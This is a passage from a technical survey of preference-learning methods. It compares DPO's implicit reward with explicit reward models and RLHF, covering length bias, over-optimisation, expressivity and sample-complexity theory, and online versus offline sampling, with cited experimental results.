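The difference affected later training. Two further rounds of training, starting from the same 2-billion-parameter DPO model, raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 10.1% to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the new pairs, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward did. Lin and colleagues trained the two kinds of model with different learning rates and numbers of epochs, which may explain some of the gap.

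Razin and colleagues, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out to explain the gap. They kept the data, the loss and the initial language model the same and changed only how the model computes a reward. An explicit reward model takes the hidden representation (or embedding) h of the whole prompt and response and computes

r(x, y) = u·h(x, y),

where u is a single learned vector that serves every response. The implicit reward depends instead on the unembeddings of the individual tokens in the response.

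### Why the exact tokens matter

Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and training prefers "Yes" to "No". If the hidden representations stay fixed, a step on this pair changes the explicit reward of any other answer in proportion to

h(x, y)·(h(x, "Yes") − h(x, "No")).

The representation of "Sure" probably resembles that of "Yes", so the reward for "Sure" rises, while the reward for "Nope" falls. The explicit model can therefore rank two words that were not in its training data.

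In the implicit model, the same step changes only the unembeddings of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives these words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, a small step lowers the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" by the same amount, in proportion to the difference of 0.4. The drop comes entirely from renormalisation, so the step doesn't change how the implicit reward ranks "Sure" against "Nope".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses and fixed hidden representations. With a small enough learning rate, the implicit and explicit reward models both eventually fit the training pairs perfectly, but the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% throughout training. The explicit model's accuracy depends on the separator that divides the chosen and rejected training representations by the widest margin. The model eventually ranks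 correctly every new pair that this separator ranks correctly. Whether this guarantee helps depends on how well the representations capture meaning.

With longer responses, the implicit reward model can do worse than chance. The formula for how training changes a new response's reward has the same form as the exact formula behind the CHES score, with a coefficient for each pair of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. For a chosen training response, the coefficient is positive if the two tokens are the same. It tends to be negative if they differ but each would be plausible in the other's place, as with synonyms, so training on a chosen response can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

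To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small language models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model were 100% accurate on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%, meaning they almost always preferred the response that disagreed. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism under conditions that favour it, because a model can easily fit particular words when it has only eight distinct responses to learn from.

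They then trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on larger datasets. The token-level tests keep the subject and change the wording, for instance by paraphrasing the responses or translating them into French or Spanish. The domain tests change the subject, for instance from general chat to mathematics and code. Average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
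|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did better under both token-level shifts, as the theory predicts. But on UltraFeedback, rewording the responses narrowed the gap, because the explicit models lost 8.7 points and the implicit ones only 4.4. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test responses already differ from the training responses mainly in wording, which would explain why the implicit models trail on those too. This is plausible, but it means that the rewording result adds little support for the theory. The implicit models' fall to chance on a second set of mathematics problems is stronger evidence.

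No one has yet explained why the implicit models led by ten points when they moved from chat to mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues didn't test either subject, so they would not have seen this lead. An explicit reward model is therefore the safer choice for new wording, but not for every kind of new text.

### Recognising without producing

Razin and colleagues also reject an earlier explanation of the gap, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit model can give every correct response a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one while multiplying the total probability of correct responses by at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 10^12 attempts, a model that rewards every correct solution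 more than any incorrect one may still need tens of millions of attempts to produce a correct one.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard. On new networks, a 1-billion-parameter implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model (98.0%). But it never generated a valid route, even for the networks in its training data.

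Two other possible causes were the reference policy's term in the implicit reward and the reward's use of hidden representations from the middle of a response. Removing the reference term from implicit reward models did not eliminate the gap, and neither did training explicit reward models on the intermediate representations.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) also found that an explicit reward model judged preferences about style better than a DPO-trained model. The benchmark has four responses to each of 1,097 tasks. The responses vary in features such as formality, length and technicality, and each prompt is written to suit one of the four. Both models came from the Tülu 3 family and were built on Llama-3.1-8B. The explicit model picked the better of two responses 62.7% of the time and the DPO model 55.4%. When choosing among all four, they were right 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, compared with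 25% for guessing. The explicit model scored higher in chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

This comparison is less controlled than Razin and colleagues' experiments, which changed only the form of the reward. Language models also wrote the prompts and the responses. The benchmark is hard for every kind of judge: the best of the 24 judges that Zhou and Li tested chose correctly among four responses only 49.3% of the time.

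### Longer answers

The implicit reward can pick up length, a surface feature, from preference data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and a smaller β made them even longer.

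The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the recorded responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the models' own answers. Park and colleagues conclude that the length bias appears when the implicit reward extrapolates beyond its training data, much as a policy in RLHF exploits a reward model on unfamiliar text.

Some of the correlation between length and implicit reward would arise even without any bias. When a model scores its own samples, the expected log-ratio of each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The log-ratios add up over the response, so longer samples tend to get higher implicit rewards regardless of what people prefer. The doubled length of the answers is better evidence of exploitation than the correlation.

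To counter the bias, Park and colleagues subtract a cost of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective (α here is a chosen constant, not a share of raters). Repeating the DPO derivation then gives the loss

−log σ(u + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)),

where |y| is a response's length in tokens. If the chosen response is longer, the length term accounts for part of the preference, and the policy has less left to learn from the pair. At matched answer lengths, this raised win rates by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

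In training on the dialogues, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as before training, and then stopped improving. The version with the length term improved steadily for two epochs. It finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers little more than half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Its win rate was higher even though GPT-4, which judged the answers, tends to favour long ones.

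### Over-optimisation

If the implicit reward were exactly right, lowering β could only raise the average true reward of the optimal policy. In the running example with A, B and C, this average rises from 1.35 at β = 1 to almost 2 at β = 0.1. So if quality falls as the policy moves away from the reference, that is a sign that the learned reward is wrong about the responses the policy now favours.

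Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured this effect in RLHF before DPO existed. A fixed "gold" reward model played the part of human labelers and supplied the data for a second reward model, the proxy. They optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, they described the result with the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

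where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The score rises at first, peaks, and then declines.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern in DPO, even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss) at seven values of β. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate against human-written summaries rose and then fell. Runs with a small β often peaked after a quarter of an epoch, so the decline does not require repeated passes over the same data.

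The smallest model did worst, reaching much higher divergences at the same settings and beginning to over-optimise almost at once. Its implicit reward also followed length more closely than the larger models' did. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, which fits Azar and colleagues' argument that a finite target keeps the policy closer to the reference.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate as the divergence grows, but don't single out this formula. Response length doesn't fully explain the over-optimisation, because models trained with Park and colleagues' length term over-optimised too.

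Rafailov and colleagues found a similar hump when they plotted win rates against the fall in the implicit reward of chosen responses on held-out data. Summaries were better when the fall was moderate and worse when it was large. The falling probability of chosen responses is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, since it occurs on both sides of the peak.

They attribute the decline to the loss not constraining responses it doesn't compare. They illustrated this with a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. After the network was fine-tuned on the preferred sequence and trained on a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC had all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made both sequences in the pair less likely.

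## How DPO compares with RLHF

A difference in results between DPO and RLHF could come from RLHF's separate reward model, its use of samples generated during training, its training algorithm, or how carefully developers tuned each method.

### When the two methods give the same policy

DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum under the conditions of the original derivation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods also agree when the reward model can learn exactly the same set of rewards that the policy can express implicitly. Both methods then fit the same logistic regression to the same data and find the same reward. This holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible responses.

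With a reference policy, their proof also assumes that the network can represent the best policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that the result survives without this assumption. A DPO policy is always the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so reinforcement learning on that reward leads back to the same policy. (With only one label per pair, the shared loss may have no minimum.)

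Swamy and colleagues argue from information theory that a reward model trained on a set of comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and that sampling from the policy adds no information about them. If RLHF does better with the same data, the reason must be the limits of the models, how they learn from finite data, or imperfect training.

### Limits on the policy and the reward model

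Shi and colleagues analyse the case where data is unlimited but the reward model, the policy model, or both are not expressive enough. They measure performance by the KL-regularised objective, computed with the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods are optimal | DPO is optimal, RLHF may be worse |
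| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is the best possible, DPO may be worse | Either can win |

Their example of a limited policy uses the one-parameter policy from Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample, in which response 3 always scores halfway between the other two. The true rewards are now 12, 12 and 0, β = 1, the reference policy is uniform, and θ must stay between −2 and 2.

DPO leaves θ at zero, so the mean reward stays at 8. Response 3 loses almost every comparison, but its losses to response 1 push θ up exactly as much as its losses to response 2 push it down. RLHF uses the rewards directly, and moving θ in either direction makes response 3 less likely. RLHF therefore moves θ to one of its limits, where response 3 has a probability of 12% and the mean reward is 10.6.

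Online DPO does no better here, even with new human labels for the current policy's responses. Near θ = 0, a small change in θ would grow only if people preferred response 1 to response 3 more than 125% of the time, which is impossible. RLHF moves away from zero once the reward gap exceeds 3, which can happen because rewards, unlike preference rates, have no upper limit.

The result reverses if the limits are swapped, so that the policy is tabular but the reward model can only learn scores of the form (t, −t, 0). The reward model then gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF keeps the uniform policy. DPO lowers the probability of response 3 to almost zero and reaches a mean reward of nearly 12.

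When neither the reward model nor the policy model can fit its target exactly, but both can express the same rewards, DPO and RLHF perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the same one-parameter policy, ordinary DPO reaches a mean reward of 15.8 and online DPO reaches 21.0. As response 1 becomes more common during online training, the new pairs mostly compare it with response 3, and these comparisons push θ further up. Only online DPO gets new human labels in this comparison. Retraining RLHF's reward model on the same labels would remove the difference.

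Shi and colleagues give examples in which each method performs better when the policy and reward models fall short in different ways. Some of the examples are very artificial. In one, the policy can represent every distribution except the optimal one, and in another, the reward model can learn only a single function, which happens to help. The examples establish that no general ranking exists, but not how often either method would perform better in practice.

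Shi and colleagues think a limited policy is the more common problem. A reward model has to learn only the reward of a complete response, while a policy's token probabilities must also reflect what the reference policy is likely to write next. Their view is reasonable for models of equal size, but developers sometimes give the policy far more capacity than the reward model. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT, which had a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion.

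Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, but lost when the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was too. The results match the theory, but if online DPO still got its labels from the true reward, the setup itself put RLHF at a disadvantage whenever the reward model was limited.

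Even with adequate models, the two methods take different paths to the optimum. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampler called PILAF, which favours pairs with large implicit reward gaps to offset the flatness of the logistic curve at those gaps. Online DPO with PILAF approximately follows the gradient of the RLHF objective, but the approximation gets worse as rewards grow. If the implicit reward differences are off by 0.1, their theorem bounds the distortion of each pair's contribution to the gradient at about 5% when rewards range from 0 to 1, and at 60% when they range from 0 to 4. In their experiments, RLHF's lead over online DPO grew as they raised the reward scale from 0.4 to 4.

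### Learning a reward from few comparisons

With limited data, RLHF may have an advantage even if both models can represent their targets. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the first token's reward depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, so with n comparisons its squared error is of order k log d / n, while DPO's is of order d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d / n is about 14 times smaller than d/n.

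DPO loses the sparsity because, as in the earlier two-token example, the optimal log-ratio of the first token includes the value of what can follow it. That value can depend on all d features even when the reward depends on only a few, so DPO has many more numbers to estimate.

The theorem doesn't establish an advantage over DPO for a computationally efficient method of reward learning. The rate k log d / n requires a search for the best set of k features, which is computationally hard. The efficient alternative, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, has a guarantee of order √(k log d / n). Ignoring constants, this is smaller than d/n, the lower bound on DPO's error, only below about 14,000 comparisons in the example, but that lower bound applies only above about d², or a million, comparisons. Developers also don't normally train reward models with a sparsity penalty.

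Some evidence supports the general idea. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, either with DPO or as an explicit reward model. As the data shrank, the explicit model learned the preferences better than DPO did, for both overall quality and safety. They also cite a finding that 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features can be enough for effective fine-tuning.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had earlier compared the methods for rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. Apart from a term for the cost of the KL penalty, they bound the shortfall in true reward by

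RLHF: √(d_R/n),

DPO: d_P/(βn).

A reward with fewer features than the policy therefore favours RLHF. If both have 100 features and β = 0.1, the bounds are equal at 10,000 comparisons. RLHF's bound is lower with less data and DPO's is lower with more, so Nika and colleagues suggest that DPO performs better when data are plentiful.

This last conclusion doesn't hold when the reward model and the policy use the same features. Both methods then solve the same logistic regression and return the same policy, as long as no limit on the size of the weights affects the solution. Shi and colleagues also observe this. The bounds give different rates for this same policy, so at least one of them must be loose.

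Nika and colleagues also find that DPO has an advantage when the reward model cannot represent the true reward. RLHF's bound then includes a constant error that more data cannot remove, while DPO's extra error is β times a KL divergence between the optimal policy and its best approximation. They propose reducing β as the data grow, which shrinks the extra error toward zero if that divergence stays bounded. But a smaller β also makes the optimal policy more extreme, so the divergence can grow in proportion to 1/β, and the extra error then does not shrink.

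### Alignment as learning a distribution

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from preferences and derives training objectives without assuming that the goal is to maximise a reward. It posits an ideal policy π* and assumes that people prefer a to b with probability

π*(a|x)^γ / (π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ).

With γ = 1, this is the preference-matching ideal of Hu, He and Wipf. The paper derives three ways to estimate π*:

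- Preference likelihood fits the policy's own probabilities to the labels. It resembles DPO without the reference policy in the log-ratios.
- Preference distillation first trains a reward model, then fits the policy to the preference probabilities that the reward model predicts.
- Reverse KL also trains a reward model, then maximises its score plus γ times the policy's entropy. Without the entropy term, this is the reward part of RLHF.

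In practice, each objective also has a KL penalty towards a reference policy, but the theory omits it. Without the penalty, all three methods have errors that shrink in proportion to 1/n. For preference likelihood, the error bound multiplies the complexity of the policy class by a coverage factor, because the policy learns only from the labelled responses. For reverse KL, the coverage factor multiplies only the complexity of the reward class, because the policy trains on its own samples.

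Suppose the policy class has a complexity of 1,000 and a coverage factor of 100, the reward class has a complexity of 100 and a coverage factor of 10, and γ = 1. The bounds are then 100,000/n for preference likelihood and 2,000/n for reverse KL. If the reward class had the same complexity and coverage factor as the policy class, the bound for reverse KL would be 101,000/n, slightly worse than the bound for preference likelihood. In this theory, on-policy sampling therefore helps only if the reward is easier to learn than the policy or the data cover it better.

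*Beyond RLHF* overstates the result by presenting it as the first theoretical confirmation that RLHF outperforms DPO. Both results are upper bounds, and they concern related objectives, not DPO and RLHF themselves. The reverse-KL bound also contains 1/γ², so it becomes infinite at γ = 0, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF.

### Judging and producing

Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between judging a response and producing one. Suppose a model is learning to get through a maze. A reward model only has to recognise paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy must output the right turn at every point.

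The argument is that neural networks tend to find simple functions that fit their data, so a reward model can learn a simple rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then optimizes a policy for this rule. RLHF therefore searches only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons equally well. If DPO's search could be restricted in the same way, the two methods would give the same result.

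Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia models. They used the DPO loss throughout, so the optimiser could not have caused any difference. In the offline version, the model learned directly from human comparisons. In the online version, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked 25 samples per prompt, and DPO trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results, and the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the human data or a small part of it.

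They also tried to rule out other explanations. Taking more training steps on the offline data did not close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online version barely changed the result, so more data alone doesn't seem to help. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

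The theory predicts that the gap disappears when producing a good summary is as easy as judging one. For two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. It also gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human-written summary, and copying that summary is enough to score well.

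Both results fit the prediction, but the ROUGE-L result also has a simpler explanation. A reward model has no access to the wording of human summaries outside its training data, so it may have ranked the new samples badly. Online training would then fail however hard judging summaries is compared with producing them.

### Where the explanations conflict

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap between judging and producing to a policy too limited to represent the optimum. Swamy and colleagues argue that the policy could represent the optimum but needs more data to find it. If they are right, more data should eventually close the gap, but it won't if the policy is too limited. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points is consistent with both explanations, because even the full dataset may be too small.

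The two papers also disagree about one experiment. Swamy and colleagues repeated their test with comparisons drawn only from the fine-tuned starting model. Online training from that model roughly matched offline DPO, but a further online round starting from the DPO model improved the win rate. Shi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that online DPO can't improve much on DPO when the policy is too limited, but only the first of these results supports that claim.

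Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian-cycle experiment challenges the judging-and-producing account more directly, because the implicit reward model learned to judge routes without learning to produce them. Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend on exact tokens, which would give explicit reward models an advantage even if judging and producing were equally hard.

Another explanation, based on coverage, is that DPO does worse because its loss doesn't control responses outside the data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but object that adding a KL penalty to DPO closes only part of the gap, and that their online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation. Their objection is fair for runs from the same starting model. But when they started a second round from the DPO model, they also made that model the new reference policy. This loosens the overall penalty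 and could explain some of that round's gain.

### What controlled experiments separate

Early comparisons of DPO and PPO gave mixed results. DPO beat PPO in the original DPO experiments, but Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model was fairly weak. They also summarise two larger comparisons from 2024. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues) found that PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks when it used normalised advantage estimates, large batches and gradual updates to the reference model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues) found that PPO could beat DPO with a good reward model. These studies compared whole procedures, so the loss, the sampling and the reward model varied together.

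*DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a reward-based method, cautions that comparing such a method with DPO does not give both equal information, because DPO uses no explicit reward model. It recommends comparing reward-based methods with PPO, using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses. Swamy and colleagues avoid much of this problem in their online experiments because they trained their reward model on the same comparisons as DPO.

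*Beyond RLHF* compared its objectives with existing methods on Reddit summaries, using GPT-4 as the judge. REBEL, an existing method, fits differences in log-ratios to differences in reward.

| Method | Trains a reward model | Win rate, Pythia 2.8B | Win rate, Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Preference likelihood | No | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| REBEL | Yes | 71.0% | 82.5% |
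| Preference distillation | Yes | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| RLHF | Yes | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Reverse KL | Yes | 73.0% | 84.0% |

The largest difference is between methods with and without a reward model. Distillation did as well as RLHF, so the advantage of using a reward model does not depend on a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm. The pattern was weaker for general chat, where the methods used an existing reward model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.1% on Arena-Hard after DPO and 39.8% after REBEL, although REBEL did better on AlpacaEval 2.

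**Sampling.** *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the model that generated responses was refreshed, while keeping the source of labels fixed. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For general instructions, a single reward model scored the responses. Offline DPO used responses from the starting model only, semi-online DPO refreshed the generator every few steps, and online DPO refreshed it at every step. The table gives scores in percent, with two judges for Arena-Hard.

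| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, first judge | Arena-Hard, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On math problems whose answers were checked by a program, offline DPO raised Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%. Refreshing the generator every 100 steps raised it to 58.9%, and online DPO and GRPO both scored between 58% and 59%. Fresh samples therefore help even when the labels come from a checker instead of a learned reward.

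This seems to contradict Swamy and colleagues' claim that on-policy samples have no value of their own, but the two studies use "online" differently. In their main comparison, Swamy and colleagues' online version samples once from the starting model and ranks the samples with a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues would call this offline. Swamy and colleagues' Reddit experiments mainly measure the benefit of replacing human-labelled pairs with ranked samples from the model itself, while Lanchantin and colleagues measure the additional benefit of refreshing those samples during training. In the mathematics experiments, a checker also supplies new information about each new answer, so the information-theoretic argument doesn't apply to those results.

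The choice between DPO and GRPO matters much less when both use the same sampling and rewards. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, the two were about equal on mathematics, and which scored higher on Arena-Hard depended on the judge. The methods still differ in slightly more than the loss, because GRPO uses the reward scores of all the sampled responses, while DPO uses only which one is best and which is worst.

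**Tuning and starting point.** These can reverse a ranking. Swamy and colleagues report that careful tuning brought offline DPO well above its scores in earlier papers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on a public dialogue dataset, using DPO or a reward-based method that it calls "direct reward". It then measured how often each result beat the original instruction-tuned model, leaving out ties:

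| Training began from | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, direct reward | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 46.9% | 72.4% | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| The same model after further SFT | 82.0% | 73.8% | 54.2% | 75.9% |

For Qwen, DPO did much worse than the reward-based method before a round of supervised fine-tuning and clearly better after it. For Gemma, the reward-based method did better from both starting points. The reversal for Qwen is too large to dismiss, but small differences mean little because the two methods were never compared directly, and 507 of the 800 comparisons for Gemma with DPO from the instruction-tuned model were ties.

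### DPO in current training

GRPO has taken over much of PPO's former role. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls it the dominant reinforcement learning method for language models and the default in most open-source alignment frameworks, including TRL, OpenRLHF and veRL. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute its spread to its success in training models that reason at length before answering. They describe DPO as popular for open-ended tasks, where simple offline training is attractive and no program can check the answer.

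Developers also combine the two approaches. The *Thomson* run, for example, used DPO before reinforcement learning. Semi-online DPO is more practical than fully online training at similar accuracy, because many machines can produce responses in parallel without waiting for each update.
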